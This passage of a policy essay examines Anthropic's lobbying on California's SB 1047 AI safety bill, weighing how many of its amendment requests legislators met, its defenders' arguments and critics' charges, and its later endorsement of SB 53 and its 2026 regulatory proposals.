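On 21 August, before either house had voted on the amended bill, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Newsom a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

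Amodei listed three benefits of the bill. Companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, which some had not done. Linking a company's liability to the quality of its plan would give it a reason to write a good one. The bill would also push developers to invest in the science of reducing risk, not only in making their models more powerful. He thought the cost of compliance was manageable for companies like his, and warned that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away.

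Amodei's main remaining worry was that the audits could bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred. The agency's safety guidance was not binding, but its rules for auditors were, and auditors would have to check whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". He did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement but found the wording ambiguous. He also called the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach".

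Anthropic wrongly wrote that the Attorney General "retains" broad authority to seek such orders, when the August amendments had created that authority, as Lovely had noticed. The mistake made the amendments look more favourable to Anthropic than they were, so it was probably not a tactic. Anthropic also listed whistleblower protection as an issue that legislators had not addressed, though they had narrowed the duties of contractors.

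Amodei disagreed with TechNet about federal law. He thought Congress might in theory be the best place to deal with national security risks, but doubted it would act in time. A year later, Anthropic (2025) used much the same reasoning in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, where it backed Wiener's next bill outright and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047.

Amodei also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, because they had been slow to remove burdensome provisions. In July, Anthropic had said its changes could broaden support, and to some extent they did. Lovely reported that Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, now found it "very reasonable", and that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, praised the amendments. Lovely expected no other major AI company to come to support the bill, and apart from Musk's endorsement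 he was right. Andreessen Horowitz's objections were never mainly about the provisions Anthropic wanted removed as extraneous, such as uniform pricing.

### Most of the changes, or half of them?

The table can support both Lovely's "most" and Anthropic's "halfway". Of the fifteen requests, legislators met five, partly met six and refused four. Eleven were at least partly met, which fits Lovely's description. If a partly met request counts as half, the total is eight out of fifteen, just over half. Of the six main requests, legislators met two, partly met two and refused two.

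Mikhail Samin, who later wrote a long critique of Anthropic's leadership, reached a more lopsided count of five requests met, three partly met and only one refused, the longer deadline for reporting incidents. He used it to argue that "halfway" was misleading. But his figures add up to nine, and the letter has fifteen requests. Nine of those are minor requests, including the reporting deadline, so he may have counted only the minor ones. They do come out at five, three and one if rated somewhat more generously than in the table. His count cannot be right for the whole letter, because the final bill also kept the identity checks on cloud customers, which Anthropic had asked legislators to delete.

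Counting requests also gives a reporting deadline the same weight as the whole system of enforcement. If fines before harm were the most important part of the bill, Anthropic got what mattered most, and Lovely's word is the better one. Those who care more about audits, whistleblowers and court orders can point out that legislators kept or strengthened all three despite Anthropic's objections. By any count, legislators refused at least one request, so they never met the condition Anthropic had set in July for its guaranteed support.

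## How did Anthropic's defenders answer, and how strong are their replies?

Few people defended Anthropic to Lovely directly. When he wrote about the August amendments, a company spokesperson told him only that Anthropic was reviewing the new language. Replies on X to his thread about the company's letter are hard to find. On LessWrong, his article received one comment, from a reader who regretted once expecting AI companies to support sensible rules. The closest thing to a rebuttal appeared on the EA Forum, and it addressed the bill more than Anthropic.

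Most of the arguments for Anthropic were replies to people other than Lovely. Some answered a Vox article from the same summer or critics of the company's two letters. Others answered the critique Mikhail Samin posted on LessWrong in November 2025.

### The exchange under Lovely's article

The EA Forum reader disliked some of the amendments but thought compromise was normal for such an unusual law. The reader thought the original bill had two big flaws. The state could sue a company before any damage had occurred, and a developer could avoid the computing threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones. The reader also warned that treating all of industry as "The Enemy" would make the movement lose allies.

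Another reader asked what was wrong with acting before harm occurs, since the law already does so by banning drunk driving and requiring drugs to be tested. The first reader replied that drunk driving is a crime in itself, that a company needs approval to sell a drug but not to develop one, and that nobody can sue over harm that has not happened. The other reader answered that drunk driving is a crime because it is risky, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

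That answer is right. Damages require a victim to compensate, but a fine for breaking a safety rule does not, and neither does a court order to stop an imminent threat. Those were the remedies the July bill gave the state before harm occurred. The drug comparison helps the objector more, because SB 1047's duties began before training, when the public was not yet using the model. But thieves can steal an unreleased model, and at release the bill was milder than drug law, since developers didn't need permission. The worry about split training runs is a reason to tighten the bill, which Anthropic was not asking for.

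### Would a weaker bill have had a better chance?

Samin wrote that Anthropic had lobbied hard to water down SB 1047, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than its rivals only because of internal pressure. A commenter called this alone "basically unforgiveable". Someone who appears to be Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's alignment team, replied that the three claims were "complicated, false, and false". Anthropic did want a weaker bill, he wrote, but only because the stronger one could not have become law, and Newsom vetoed the weaker one anyway.

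The commenter asked how Anthropic could have known that, and whether open support from one of about three leading companies wouldn't have improved the strong bill's chances. The reply was that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of context. That may be true, but the reply included no evidence an outsider could check.

The Senate had passed an earlier, stronger version of the bill 32 to 1, so the obstacle was Newsom, not the legislature. Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. Anthropic, like everyone else, was probably guessing about what Newsom would sign. Its guess looks better in hindsight, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower law.

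This defence doesn't explain why Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign the bill. A company that weakened a bill to help it pass would have a strong reason to support the amended version.

### Would early rules have fixed poor practices in place?

Anthropic had warned in July that detailed rules could lock the industry into bad habits. The best defence of this view came in 2025 from an AI company employee, apparently at Anthropic, who had publicly supported SB 1047 along with many colleagues. The employee was happy for a law to require something like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but not to dictate its contents, and said that turning the ideas of 2023 into law would have been "a serious mistake". A critic asked when the right time would be, given how soon Amodei expected far more dangerous models. The employee replied that the question made no sense without specifying which rules.

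This is a sensible distinction, but SB 1047 was already fairly permissive. Under the July text, developers chose their own tests, and their plans had to include a procedure for changing the plan. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, an analysis on LessWrong, argues that asking for reproducible tests probably wouldn't make companies settle on the wrong ones sooner. It adds that a company that can't describe a test precisely probably can't run it reliably either.

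Guidance from the Frontier Model Division was a better reason to worry about lock-in, but legislators cut the division in August. After that, the lock-in argument applied mainly to the binding rules for auditors. The employee's position also shows that someone could take lock-in seriously and still support the bill.

### Would a new agency have given bad guidance?

One LessWrong commenter on the Vox article offered a good-faith reading of Anthropic's position, in which the agency might give such poor guidance that it would be safer to leave decisions to companies, which have a financial reason to avoid catastrophes. Another replied that official guidance would only add to companies' precautions, since no company would drop a useful one just because the agency had not mentioned it. The second commenter guessed that the agency would be worth having even if its guidance had a 60 to 80 percent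 chance of being useless.

Whether that is right depends on how much harm useless guidance does. Suppose the agency has a 30 percent chance of producing good guidance and a 70 percent chance of producing useless guidance. It is then worth having only if the harm from useless guidance is less than about 43 percent of the benefit from good guidance. If the chance of good guidance is 20 percent, the limit falls to 25 percent. The commenter thought the harm was small, mostly wasted attention, which seems plausible for companies this rich. But the estimate leaves out the possibility the other commenter had raised, that guidance could make safety worse.

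Abolishing the agency has drawbacks too. *Re* notes that under Anthropic's proposal, courts might end up judging the quality of safety plans, despite having no specialists in the field. A commenter there added that governments need years to build a competent agency, so they have to start now if very powerful AI is two or three years away. Samin pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute as proof that a government can hire people who have built frontier models. California might not have managed to do the same, but Anthropic had no strong reason to assume it couldn't.

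Another commenter under the same analysis explained why liability cannot replace enforcement before harm. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for a $1 billion accident, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful, but it couldn't cover a $400 billion accident, and most of that loss would fall on other people. The commenter proposed penalizing the risk itself, as regulators do with nuclear plants. Someone else suggested compulsory insurance, and Anthropic's August letter listed insurance regulation among the possible incentives. This is the most serious problem for the deterrence model, and Anthropic's defenders had little to say about it.

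### Self-interest and the comparison with rivals

A commenter on the Vox article thought SB 1047 might have helped Anthropic's business, because Anthropic was perhaps the best prepared to comply and its competitors would have struggled more. If so, greed is a poor explanation for its objections to the bill. Anthropic also offered to accept liability, which Lovely thought no AI company wanted.

But the requirement Anthropic wanted to keep, that companies have a safety plan, would have been a small burden because it already had one. It asked legislators to remove the fines for inadequate plans and the agency that would have overseen the plans, both of which could have burdened it. Either self-interest or a sincere belief in flexible rules would explain these requests.

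Defenders make a stronger case when they compare Anthropic with other companies. Samin conceded that its competitors behaved much worse and were more dishonest. He attributed the difference to Anthropic's need to keep up appearances with its own staff, and neither he nor Hatfield-Dodds published evidence that would settle the point. Even if Samin is right, a company that yields to its safety staff still differs from companies that don't. On SB 1047, though, Elon Musk of xAI went further than Anthropic by endorsing the bill outright.

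Some of the company's defenders did not defend its lobbying. One commenter went through the Vox article point by point, rejected its thesis and praised Anthropic for doing "lots of good things", but on SB 1047 wrote, "Yep, Anthropic's policy advocacy seems bad." Critics also wanted Anthropic judged against a higher standard than the behaviour of OpenAI or Meta. *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?* argues that a responsible developer would use its influence to make strong policies more acceptable.

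One reader of Samin's critique attributed such disagreements to differences in how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. The same compromise can seem pragmatic to someone who thinks the danger is low and unacceptable to someone who thinks it is high. That probably explains much of the anger, but people with very different estimates should still be able to agree on what Anthropic did.

### Did Anthropic try to kill the bill?

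The only public evidence Samin gave for this charge came from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Tegmark told Vox that Anthropic's amendments touched on the remit of every committee in the legislature, which would give each one another chance to kill the bill. He called this "a cynical procedural move". A LessWrong reader thought the claim was worth investigating and "would be pretty bad" if true.

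The July letter fits the charge poorly. Anthropic addressed it to the chair of the Appropriations Committee and wrote about what "the final committee" might accept, so it apparently expected the decision to be made there. Its requests covered many subjects, but so did the bill, and several only asked to delete sections. Anthropic could only propose amendments, and Wiener chose which to adopt. The bill left the committee heavily amended and passed the Assembly 13 days later.

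Anthropic could still have had a hidden motive. In the reply Samin quotes, its spokesperson talked about American competitiveness and adaptable rules but did not address the procedural charge. However, Tegmark offered no document or inside account, and his inference from the range of amendments is weak.

### Was Anthropic more hostile in private?

Nearly all the evidence here comes from anonymous sources. Samin reported that Anthropic's leaders at first told employees that a "patchwork" of state laws would be terrible and that the company should push only for federal legislation. He said they softened after staff objected. He also reported that Anthropic representatives had argued in private meetings in Europe that governments should not make safety plans compulsory. He had earlier declined to describe one such meeting because the details would identify his source.

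An EA Forum commenter also wrote that a few people in Washington and the EU had said Anthropic opposed regulation more firmly in private than in public. The commenter had tried to get them to say this on the record, but they refused.

Several similar reports are stronger evidence than one, though they may come from the same few people. The "patchwork" story is believable because Anthropic said publicly in 2025 that it preferred federal law to a patchwork of state rules. The European story is harder to interpret because Samin's account doesn't make clear whether Anthropic opposed any compulsory plan, which would contradict its public position, or only a detailed one, which would not.

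The defence also relies on undisclosed evidence. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he had a lot of non-public information pointing "in very different directions", but he did not share it. Richard Ngo, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, complained that readers could not easily separate Samin's evidence from his inferences.

In three places readers can check Samin against the July letter, and each time he overstates what Anthropic wanted:

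- He wrote that Anthropic opposed "any form of pre-harm enforcement whatsoever". It wanted to keep some, for example against companies that ignored their own plans.
- He wrote that it opposed a requirement to develop safety plans. It proposed that requirement itself, and objected to the state setting standards for the contents.
- He wrote that it wanted whistleblower protections removed. It did ask to remove those covering contractors, but for a developer's own employees it asked to narrow them.

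Samin's milder claim, that Anthropic worked to weaken the bill, is plainly true. His errors all make the company look worse, which is a reason to be cautious about the claims only he can check.

### Did Anthropic support the final bill?

Advocates in California put their position in a letter's subject line, as lobbying guides recommend, so that the governor's staff can sort the mail. Anthropic's July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in its subject line, but its August letter to Newsom had only the bill's number and author. Samin and others concluded that Anthropic had not formally supported the bill, and that it knew how to do so.

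Press reports differed on whether Anthropic supported the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had "announced its support". Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that Anthropic "declined to explicitly support or oppose" the final version. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quoted both Amodei's view that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs and his doubts.

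Brice is right. Amodei told Newsom that he hoped to inform the decision. He set out pros and cons and discussed what should happen "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted", but he never asked the governor to sign. The letter still probably helped the bill a little, because it undercut the claim that no leading developer could accept the bill. Anthropic also did not break its conditional promise from July by stopping short of support.

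After the veto, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the bill "not perfect" but "a promising first step", according to KQED. This was warmer than anything in the August letter, but it came too late to affect the outcome. Samin suspected that Anthropic was deliberately ambiguous so that it could tell investors like Amazon that it had not backed the bill and tell its staff that it had. Anthropic could have used the letter that way, but Samin gave no example of the company telling the two groups different things.

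### SB 53 and Amodei's proposals in 2026

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the headline of its announcement on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. So the company was willing to back a state law openly, even though it preferred a federal one. But SB 53 was mainly a transparency law and much closer to what Anthropic had always wanted, so the endorsement is poor evidence that it would have accepted something stricter.

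Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is less consistent. Clark publicly warned that the fines in the bill were a risk to "smaller companies", and the bill's sponsor replied that it covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing power. Anthropic later counted RAISE among the laws it had helped to pass.

In June 2026 the company's position changed much more. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by outside experts and for government power to block their release. To argue for regulation, he compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs. Tegmark had used much the same comparison against Anthropic's amendments two years earlier, telling Vox they were "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added calls for evaluators working inside companies,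 limits on AI systems building their successors, and government power to block risky training. He still rejected a general pause.

These proposals go well beyond SB 1047. In August 2024 Anthropic had told Newsom that prescriptive rules like those in aerospace and the car industry might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". The June essay came 22 months later and the November one 27 months later, roughly on that schedule. This timing is the best evidence that Anthropic's "too early" objection was sincere.

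Two facts complicate the defense that strict rules were premature in 2024. First, the August letter said prescriptive rules should wait until safety practices were better established, whereas in June 2026 Amodei called on Congress for strict rules mainly on the grounds that the dangers had become undeniable. Second, as Samin points out, Amodei had already asked the Senate in July 2023 for compulsory testing and audits during training, with standards that models would have to meet before release. He may have sincerely believed in 2024 that it was too early, but he had asked Congress for strict rules a year before, and the California rules he resisted were milder.

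Delay also had a drawback. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, so California could already have had auditors at work by the time Amodei asked for compulsory testing.

Sceptics doubt Amodei's motives now as well. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to an earlier essay in the series, noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Besides the essays, Anthropic has published a legislative proposal, promised to put substantial money behind it and begun working with outside evaluators. But Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's latest proposals. Lovely complained in 2024 that AI companies liked regulation until a specific bill was about to pass, and Congress has not yet tested whether that is true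 of Anthropic.
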